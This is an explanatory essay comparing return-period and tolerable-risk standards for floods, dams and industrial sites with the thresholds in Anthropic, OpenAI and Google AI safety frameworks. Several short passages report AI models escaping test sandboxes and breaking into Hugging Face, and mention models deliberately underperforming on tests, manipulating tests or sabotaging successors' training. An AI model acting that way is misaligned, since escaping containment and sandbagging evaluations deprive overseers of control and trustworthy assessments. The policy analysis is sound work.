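# Return-period standards for floods, dams and catastrophe insurance, and what they suggest for AI risk thresholds

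## Return periods, loss curves and risk limits

A return period measures how rare a disaster is. Engineers who build levees and dams, and regulators who supervise insurers, use it (or the corresponding yearly probability) to decide how bad an event a structure or a company must survive. The US National Flood Insurance Program, for example, bases its standards on the flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. Other industries also set numerical limits, but in different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

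The companies that build the most capable AI systems also worry about catastrophe, but they mostly set limits on what a model can do and rarely state the yearly chance of disaster they accept. To judge whether they could state one, as engineers do, we need some vocabulary, mostly from flood engineering and industrial safety. Several of the terms are easy to misread.

### Yearly chances and lifetimes

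The basic quantity is the annual exceedance probability, the chance that an event of a given size or larger happens in any one year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a yearly chance of 10 percent gives a 10-year event, 1 percent a 100-year event, and 0.2 percent a 500-year event.

A "100-year flood" has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, whatever happened the year before. The name misleads people because it suggests that a town which flooded last year can expect 99 quiet years. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which operates more than 7,500 river gauges, explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a thousand years of records would hold about ten floods of that size or larger, with some gaps of 15 years or fewer and others of 150 or more. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" over 98 years ranged from 4 to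 28 years and averaged about 10. USGS now encourages people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood", which is clumsier but harder to misunderstand.

Someone buying a house usually cares about a longer span than one year. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

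1 − (1 − p)^n

A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage (p = 0.01, n = 30), the chance of no flood is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the chance of at least one flood is about 26 percent. Over a century, the chance of at least one rises to 63 percent. That still leaves a better than one-in-three chance of a century with no 100-year flood, so the name is a poor guide to when such floods occur.

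The formula assumes that the years are independent and that p stays the same. If p changes from year to year, each year needs its own factor in the product. The formula can also be solved for p. A designer who will accept a 10 percent chance of exceeding the design event over a 50-year working life needs a yearly chance of about 0.21 percent, which makes the design event a 475-year one. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, by Cheng, Peng and colleagues, prefers to start from the lifetime. It points out that people routinely read return periods as waiting times, while the practical question is how large the worst flood or insured loss might be over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. For a hazard that holds steady, the two descriptions are equivalent, but the lifetime version is harder to dismiss.

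### Hazard, failure and loss

The risk of deaths from a flood depends on at least three separate probabilities: that the hazard exceeds some level, that the defence fails, and that a given loss follows from the failure. A 1 percent flood therefore does not imply a 1 percent chance of disaster. People confuse these probabilities without noticing, and they can also mistake the return period of a storm for that of a flood. A 100-year storm need not produce a 100-year flood, as USGS's *100-year flood* notes, because dry ground soaks up rain that saturated ground sheds into the stream.

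The chance of high water differs from the chance of flooding mostly because engineers don't know exactly how strong the defence is. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), a Dutch handbook from the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, explains that the two would be equal only if engineers knew the exact water level at which the levee breaches. Test borings into the soil under a levee are often dozens or even hundreds of metres apart, and nobody knows exactly what lies between them. A levee may therefore fail at fairly low water or hold well above its design level. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees hydropower dams, similarly warns in its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) that the probability of crossing a calculated limit, such as the point where calculated load exceeds calculated strength, is not the probability of failure.

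Some invented numbers show how far apart the three can be. Suppose the river tops a levee's design level in 1 year out of 100. Suppose the levee breaches in one in ten of those years, and also, through some hidden weakness, in one in a thousand of the ordinary years. The yearly chance of a breach is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500, and half of it comes from years in which the water never reached the design level. For the third step, the Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) textbook chapter TU Delft's *Safety Standards* multiplies the chance of the accident by the chance that a person on the spot dies if it happens. The chapter uses one in ten as a conservative value for Dutch floods. On that figure, someone living permanently behind this levee has a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000 of drowning.

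So "1 in 100", "1 in 500" and "1 in 5,000" are all correct figures for the same levee. Standards in two industries may limit different figures, so it is worth checking which of the three each one limits before comparing them.

The middle figure also changes as engineers learn more. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection treats a flood probability as a measure of what engineers know, so it can fall even when nothing physical has changed. For example, when a new reservoir fills for the first time and the dam holds, engineers judge a breach much less likely than they did the week before, though the dam's properties are the same.

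### Reading the curves

A flood's size and its return period give one point on an exceedance curve. The curve plots the size of an event on the horizontal axis and the yearly chance of an event at least that large on the vertical axis. It falls from left to right because larger events are rarer. Insurers draw the same curve for financial losses. An F-N curve is the version for deaths, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts usually plot it with logarithmic scales on both axes so that small and very large accidents fit on the same page.

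TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds an F-N curve for an example installation where only two accidents can happen. One kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100. The other kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The table lists readings from that curve alongside two points from an exceedance curve for an imaginary river.

| Curve | Level | Yearly chance of that level or more | Return period |
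|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance curve (river flow) | 10,000 cubic feet per second | 2% | 50 years |
| Exceedance curve (river flow) | 15,000 cubic feet per second | 1% | 100 years |
| F-N curve (deaths) | 10 deaths | 1.1% | about 91 years |
| F-N curve (deaths) | 100 deaths | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The 1.1 percent is the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people, so it adds the 1 percent chance of an accident that kills exactly ten to the 0.1 percent chance of one that kills 100. The curve also depends on whether the vertical axis shows the chance of "N or more" deaths or "more than N". When N is 100, the curve is at 0.1 percent under the first convention but at zero under the second. FERC uses "or more" and cautions that the difference is sometimes important.

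The area under the F-N curve is the expected number of deaths per year, or annualized life loss. It can be calculated directly by multiplying each accident's yearly probability by its deaths and adding the results. For this installation, that gives 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2 deaths a year. The small and large accidents contribute half each, but the total doesn't show this. Dividing 0.2 by the 1.1 percent chance of any accident gives an average of about 18 deaths per accident, although no accident at this installation kills 18 people. The whole curve is useful because an average of one death every five years can come from frequent small accidents or rare large ones.

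### Tolerable-risk limits and ALARP

These curves don't show how much risk is too much. Owners and regulators define that with a tolerable-risk limit, which is a yearly probability, or an expected yearly loss of life, above which they expect someone to reduce the risk.

Limits come in two kinds, one for individuals and one for populations, because a risk that is small for each person can still cause many deaths across a population. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. Many buyers would accept that risk, and if the maker sells 1,000 cars, the country can expect one death in a century. If the maker sells 10 million, the country can expect 100 deaths a year, and there will be a public outcry even though the risk to each driver is the same.

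Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, sets out both kinds in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For individuals, it puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. For accidents with many victims, it proposes treating a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an event killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The two-accident installation would fail that test because its chance of killing 50 or more people is 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the limit.

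HSE describes these numbers as guidelines to apply with common sense. It says the individual limits seldom decide a case because most industries keep risks far below them, and that the 50-death criterion may not suit a different kind of hazard, such as a burst dam.

To extend a single point like that to larger disasters, regulators often write the limit as a line on the F-N chart, F = C / N^α, where C sets the height and α the steepness. Choosing the steepness is a value judgement. If α is 1, a disaster with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, so a limit of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 50,000 for 500 deaths. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, and the limit for 500 deaths becomes 1 in 500,000. TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has a slope of 2, on the view that the public minds one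 accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

Most of these regimes also require risks below the limit to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes this test as a comparison weighted in favour of safety. The owner must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

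Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require less risk reduction than ALARP. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in such calculations, so a measure that removes 0.01 expected deaths a year is worth about £10,000 a year. If the measure cost £15,000 a year, an economist would reject it, but under ALARP the owner might well have to pay for it. There is no fixed formula for how far the cost may exceed the benefit, though HSE allows a larger disproportion when the starting risk is larger. Inspectors usually don't do this calculation and instead check whether the owner follows recognised good practice. If a technology is too new to have any, the owner has to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it.

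ALARP applies to choices, so nobody can call a risk ALARP without first listing the ways to reduce it, as FERC stresses. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as "broadly acceptable" and would not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies at that level. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

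### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. It can use two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm itself, which makes it the AI counterpart of a tolerable-risk limit. Koessler and colleagues sketch one in which the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Testers can assess an ability by giving the model tasks, but to estimate the risk they would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent those people are,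 and how well the rest of society has prepared. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that three developers had published policies with capability thresholds, and that no company appeared to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. These findings would need checking against the frameworks in force today.

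## What frontier AI frameworks and laws set limits on today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have rewritten their frameworks since Koessler and colleagues looked for risk limits in 2024. The new versions describe dangerous abilities in detail, and OpenAI defines catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a yearly probability of catastrophe that it would tolerate. Where HSE gives a number, they use phrases such as "significantly more likely", "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable levels".

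Other developers seem to be in the same position. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the policies of twelve developers. The elements they share include conditions for halting development, tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities, and a schedule for those tests, but not a limit on the probability of harm. Some of the policies have changed since METR made the list.

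### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. The definition has no minimum number of deaths.

Anthropic ties its safeguards to four capability thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit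 sabotage, such as by interfering with the training of their successors.

The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most quantitative. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI probably doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, it multiplies the effective scale of models by 9, so a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. None of these numbers is a probability of harm. Despite their precision, Anthropic revised the definition in both April and July 2026 and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

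Anthropic thinks that once a model crosses a threshold, its developer should make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. For the simplest weapons, the developer should argue that neither using the product nor stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The evidence would probably include precautions against theft and restrictions that users can't reliably get around.

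That is a claim about probability, and it limits the increase in risk, not the total. Putting a number on it requires knowing how likely the catastrophe was without the model and how large an increase counts as significant. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 a year, one expert might regard a rise to 1.2 in 1,000 as trivial, and another as a 20 percent increase in the chance of mass death. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and would like third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

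Anthropic says it avoids more specific rules because AI is changing too fast to fix the tests and safeguards in advance. This view comes partly from experience. An early version of its policy required a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous capability threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it. Its policy history, Anthropic (2026), records a similar problem in February 2026, when the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. The company wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". If developers struggle to measure what a model can do, they will find it even harder to estimate the yearly chance that someone dies because of it.

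### The collective-action argument

Anthropic made stronger commitments in earlier versions of its policy. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". In the original 2023 policy, it also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's later rewrite.

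Version 3.0, in February 2026, split that commitment in two. For each capability threshold, it now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. For new biological weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, while the industry-wide recommendation would probably mean security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop even well-resourced thieves.

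Anthropic explains the split as a response to a collective-action problem. Society cares about the combined risk from all developers, but each developer controls only its own share. If a careful company pauses development to improve its safeguards while others continue without any, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

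Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and each of two careless ones has a 1 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2.1%

If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls only to about 2.0 percent. If its customers and staff move to the other two developers, and the risk for each rises to 1.1 percent, the total becomes 1 − 0.989 × 0.989, or about 2.2 percent, which is slightly higher than before the pause.

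The result depends heavily on the inputs. If all three developers start at 1 percent, the total is about 3.0 percent. If one stops and the other two again rise to 1.1 percent, the total falls to 2.2 percent, so the pause helps a great deal. The argument therefore holds only if the company that pauses is much safer than its rivals, or if the pause makes those rivals much less safe. The policy gives no estimate of either. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen, but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

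The argument also has a gap, because it explains why one company can't guarantee a low total risk but not why that company couldn't set a limit for its own models. Similarly, a dam's owner is responsible for that dam even if the next one downstream is falling apart.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend largely on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, delaying if it has to. If one competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

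Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report must cover the absolute risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic says on its policy history page that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy itself requires only an assessment of overall risk, which could be in words.

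Unlike HSE's approach, Anthropic's policy sets no numerical ceiling and gives no extra weight to safety. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and the company's Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

### OpenAI's two definitions, and the laws behind one of them

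OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

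OpenAI starts with automated tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and sets in advance the score that would suggest it has. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. OpenAI had not specified the Critical safeguards when it published the framework, and said it would halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified them.

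OpenAI's framework describes probability without numbers. OpenAI associates the High biological threshold with the danger of a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. Drawing an F-N curve from that would also require knowing how often such attacks happen now and how much more often OpenAI would allow them to happen.

OpenAI also makes a collective-action argument. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Under a numerical limit on total risk, by contrast, once some developers had used up most of the permitted risk, the rest would have to be more careful.

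A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of catastrophe includes "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet this definition but fall well short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework.

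So only the severity is specified exactly, not the probability. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a numerical limit on probability.

| Standard | How severe | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, major industrial site | 50 or more deaths | No more than 1 in 5,000 a year |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Within "acceptable levels" |
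| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently minimize" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Existential threats or global destabilization | Not "significantly more likely" |

GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, and the company handles statutes that set specific thresholds, such as SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

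OpenAI already makes some of the estimates a probability limit would need. In the compliance document, it also says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three groups of risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of human control over a model. It is still developing a method for a fourth, harmful manipulation. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further measures. The document doesn't give the acceptable level, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a model had passed, even with OpenAI's estimates.

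OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This adds a safety margin to its assessment of a model's abilities. Converting that into a margin on the chance of 50 deaths would require estimating who would misuse those abilities and how often they would succeed.

### Google's earlier warning levels

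Google's framework has a similar structure. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels below some of them. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, the new levels trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports that they cover weapons and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Version 3.1 also raises the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

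Google's new levels provide extra time to respond, much as a river forecaster gains time by adding a warning stage below flood stage. But neither the levels nor the warning stage includes an estimate of how often a disaster or flood will happen.

Google's assessments also include what Google DeepMind (2025) calls "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The announcement doesn't attach a number to these determinations, although they sound like a risk threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the company's two sets of levels. For weapons risks, the report covers Google's own assessment against both sets and independent external testing. It also covers whether the model recognised that it was in a test and deliberately underperformed.

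### Stopping a release without a probability

Developers have held models back under these policies. The clearest examples are from the second half of 2026, and those from OpenAI also show how the approach can fail.

That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra and announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet a Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

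The same month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On September 30, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

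The Critical threshold describes what a model can do, so OpenAI could decide that Astra needed stronger safeguards without estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. An advantage of test-based limits is that a company can apply them in the weeks before a release, even if people might never agree whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. HSE's inspectors similarly check for good practice instead of doing a cost-benefit calculation.

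The weakness is that the safeguards depend on the developer correctly judging what the model can do. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated the model's abilities. A levee fails in the same way when it breaches in an ordinary year because of an undetected flaw. An engineer estimating the yearly chance of a breach has to include such failures, but a developer that only checks a model against a threshold can leave out their equivalent.

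The new monitoring samples every token, a small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires about 20 percent extra computing. An ALARP calculation needs both the cost of that computing and the amount of risk that the monitoring removes. Without the second figure, nobody can judge whether the cost is disproportionate, or whether OpenAI should spend twice as much.

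In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman also call for limits on capability, in this case how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin explains. The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of about 10, and one that gives it a 1 in 5 chance has a perplexity of about 5.

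Perplexity would at least give companies a common scale, but two models with the same perplexity can carry very different risks if one is closely monitored and anyone can download the other. OpenAI partly allows for this by proposing that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It hasn't proposed where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

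### The dispute over numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues think developers should decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set their capability thresholds. They would still have developers base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.001 attacks a year. With 20 groups, each group's chance could then rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. The capability threshold should be set where a model would raise a typical group's chance by that much, and testers can try to find out which models do.

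The numbers are invented, but the calculation gives a reason for the threshold. Anthropic currently sets its threshold at help for someone with an undergraduate science degree, but readers can't work out how many more or fewer deaths to expect if it were set at a doctorate instead.

The same example shows why developers hesitate. If there are 200 groups instead of 20, the same model adds 0.01 attacks a year, which is ten times the limit. Testing the model can't determine how many groups there are. Methods for estimating such quantities exist, but their results can differ widely, and a developer eager to release a model has a reason to choose the lower figure.

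A developer can shade a "strong argument" as easily as a number, so that last worry isn't a decisive reason to reject numbers. With a number, a critic can at least point to the assumption of 20 groups and ask where it came from. The more serious danger is that a figure such as 0.001 will look more certain than it is, and people will stop questioning it.

An Oxford memo on risk tiers takes a middle position and recommends numerical limits where modelling allows them. This seems the most workable approach, and OpenAI already does something similar in part, estimating probabilities for three of its four groups of risks. The approach would produce numerical limits for the better-understood dangers and verbal limits for the rest, and companies might then concentrate on the dangers that had numbers.

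Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West raise a different objection, warning that thresholds designed specially for AI can weaken existing safety standards. If an airliner's critical systems must not fail more than once in a billion flight-hours, replacing one of them with AI doesn't justify accepting one failure in a million. This is a good argument against a separate, looser standard for AI where a strict one already applies. It is a much weaker argument against numerical thresholds, since many of the standards it would protect are numerical. It also doesn't settle what to do about a general-purpose chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, for which no older standard exists.

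Whether nuclear power and aviation are good models for AI is still disputed, and participants divided over it at a session involving the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute. Two passages in Anthropic's policy help explain why the comparison is difficult. The company won't guarantee that its protections against weapons misuse will always hold, because attackers continually adapt to them. Aircraft designers have to plan for attackers too, such as hijackers. Anthropic also won't guarantee its case against sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which a dam can't do.

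Someone must also have the authority to set a numerical limit. HSE, a public regulator, proposed limits for factories run by others. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to eventually set the limits for AI, and the developers don't seem to want to keep that role themselves. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which safety arguments are good enough. Constantin reports that OpenAI proposed in November that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

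## How flood protection levels are chosen

Public authorities have set numerical limits for floods for more than half a century, and the United States and the Netherlands chose theirs in very different ways. American officials needed a figure for a new insurance program in 1968, and a working group agreed in about a day and a half on a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. After a flood killed 1,836 people in 1953, the Dutch asked a mathematician to work out how high their sea dikes should be. The strictest Dutch standard became a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, a hundred times rarer than the American one. However, the American figure marks where insurance and building rules apply, while the Dutch one determined how much water a dike must hold back.

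### How the United States settled on 1 percent

Before the 1950s the federal government mostly responded to floods by building dams and levees, and the only flood standards were for designing those structures. Agencies that wanted to advise towns on where to build needed a less extreme standard, and at first each chose its own. Michael Robinson of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes this history in the ASFPM Foundation's collection of papers *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal dam builder, began in 1953 with a flood of roughly 50-year size or larger. The Army Corps of Engineers chose something close to the 100-year flood after 1960. The Soil Conservation Service used the 25-year flood in the countryside and the 100-year flood in towns. USGS provided 50-year figures but was reluctant to provide 100-year figures because they required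 extrapolating beyond experience.

Private insurers retreated from the flood market after the great Mississippi flood of 1927 (Knowles and Kunreuther, 2014, *Troubled Waters*). In 1968, the National Flood Insurance Act created a federal program to provide flood insurance instead. The Act didn't specify how rare a flood the program should plan for, so this still had to be decided. That December, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which had to run the program, paid for a three-day seminar of about 50 specialists at the University of Chicago, chaired by the geographer Gilbert White.

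The working group on this question had no time for an economic analysis and chose the 100-year flood because everyone present could support it. Richard Krimm, a former assistant administrator of the program, describes the choice as a compromise between a 500-year standard and a 50-year or lower one. John Sheaffer, another contributor to the ASFPM Foundation collection, writes that there was no data on 100-year floods but that the term had "a nice sound". White, in an interview published as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White*, called the TVA staff who had supplied the idea "parties to the crime" and recalled that officials "initially had to have some figure to use".

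Officials chose the 1 percent flood partly because they thought it struck a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly, according to USGS. They could also use a single figure for mapping, building rules and insurance premiums. One member of the working group wanted to allow local deviations, but the others didn't want to complicate a new program that the country badly needed.

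Costs came into dispute in 1973, when a Senate committee was considering whether to require insurance for federally backed mortgages in the mapped floodplain. The city of Savannah testified that it had suffered only $10 million of flood damage since 1900 and would have to spend between $100 million and $700 million to meet the rules. But a 73-year record has a 48 percent chance of containing no 100-year flood, so the city's past losses were weak evidence about its future ones. Other witnesses proposed using the 50-year flood or the largest flood on record, while the lawyer Jon Kusler worried that even the 100-year standard might be too lax. The committee found the 100-year standard reasonable, which largely settled the matter. E&E News' *The myth of the 100-year flood* describes the standard as a 1973 compromise between the Corps, which was building to the 200-year level, and communities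 that had relied on 5- to 20-year standards.

FEMA reviewed the standard in 1983, after the Reagan administration put it on a list of possibly burdensome regulations. Most of the 105 comments it received were strongly in favour of keeping the standard. Again, nobody compared costs with benefits. FEMA concluded that no alternative was good enough to justify the expense of switching, and by then that expense was probably the best argument for keeping the standard.

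Francis Reilly, who had worked on the program's finances, offered a partial economic defence of the 1 percent standard in 2004. Reilly estimated that under a 50-year standard the average premium would have been over $600 instead of about $325 in ordinary flood zones, and over $3,500 instead of $1,250 on wave-exposed coasts. These figures suggest that a weaker standard would have made insurance hard to sell. They don't show that 1 percent was the best choice, because they leave out the cost of building higher and include no estimate for a stricter standard.

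### One line on a map

Inside the 1 percent line, communities must regulate new building, and owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. These requirements stop at the line, although the risk just outside it is almost the same. Suppose two neighbors have federally backed mortgages, and one house has a 1.01 percent chance of flooding each year while the other has a 0.99 percent chance. Over a 30-year mortgage, each house has about a 26 percent chance of flooding, yet only the first owner has to buy insurance. Developers therefore have a good reason to build just outside the line.

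Risk also varies a great deal within the flood zone. A house by the river may flood every ten years and one at the edge every hundred. Rutherford Platt, a geographer at the University of Massachusetts, complains in the ASFPM Foundation papers that the official maps don't make this clear.

Flood maps have financial consequences, so people fight over what they include. In 1990 a National Research Council committee, of which Platt was a member, urged FEMA to include coastal erosion in its flood maps and premiums. Senator John Kerry sponsored bills to do so. Coastal property groups from Maine to Florida lobbied against them, and opponents argued that publishing erosion data would lower property values and so take property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Platt replied that, by this logic, the government couldn't publish earthquake maps either. The property owners won,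 and as of 2004 the maps for open coasts covered wave heights but not erosion.

Meanwhile flood losses kept rising, and averaged $6 billion a year around 2000. This doesn't prove that the standard failed, because losses also rise when people build more and costlier houses. But a 1 percent standard doesn't protect against larger floods, which can do the most damage behind levees. A levee built to hold back only the 100-year flood can keep a town dry for decades while it grows, leaving more to be damaged when a larger flood overtops the levee. After the Midwest floods of 1993, a federal review recommended protecting urban areas against the larger "standard project flood" that the Corps used for its own structures, and requiring insurance behind any weaker levee.

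A more serious problem is that the standard ignores what a flood would destroy. A 1 percent annual chance of flooding matters far more for a hospital than for a hayfield. Federal guidelines from the late 1970s partly addressed this by recommending 500-year protection for hospitals, emergency services and hazardous materials. In hindsight, Krimm would have required the 500-year standard along the whole coast. Neither change provides a general method for choosing the probability based on the size of the loss, which the Dutch set out to find.

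### Van Dantzig's optimum

Dutch engineers used to build dikes (levees) high enough to hold back the highest water yet seen at each place. On February 1, 1953, the North Sea rose well above that level in the southwest of the country. The government appointed a Delta Commission of engineers, which asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam for help with the economics. The Centre received the problem in October and had a provisional solution by December.

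Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, starts by ruling out complete safety. The records showed no practical upper limit to the height of a flood, so every dike leaves some chance of disaster. He then asks how much to spend on reducing that chance. The simplest form of the answer needs four assumptions.

- Raising the dike by h metres costs a fixed sum I, plus k for each metre.
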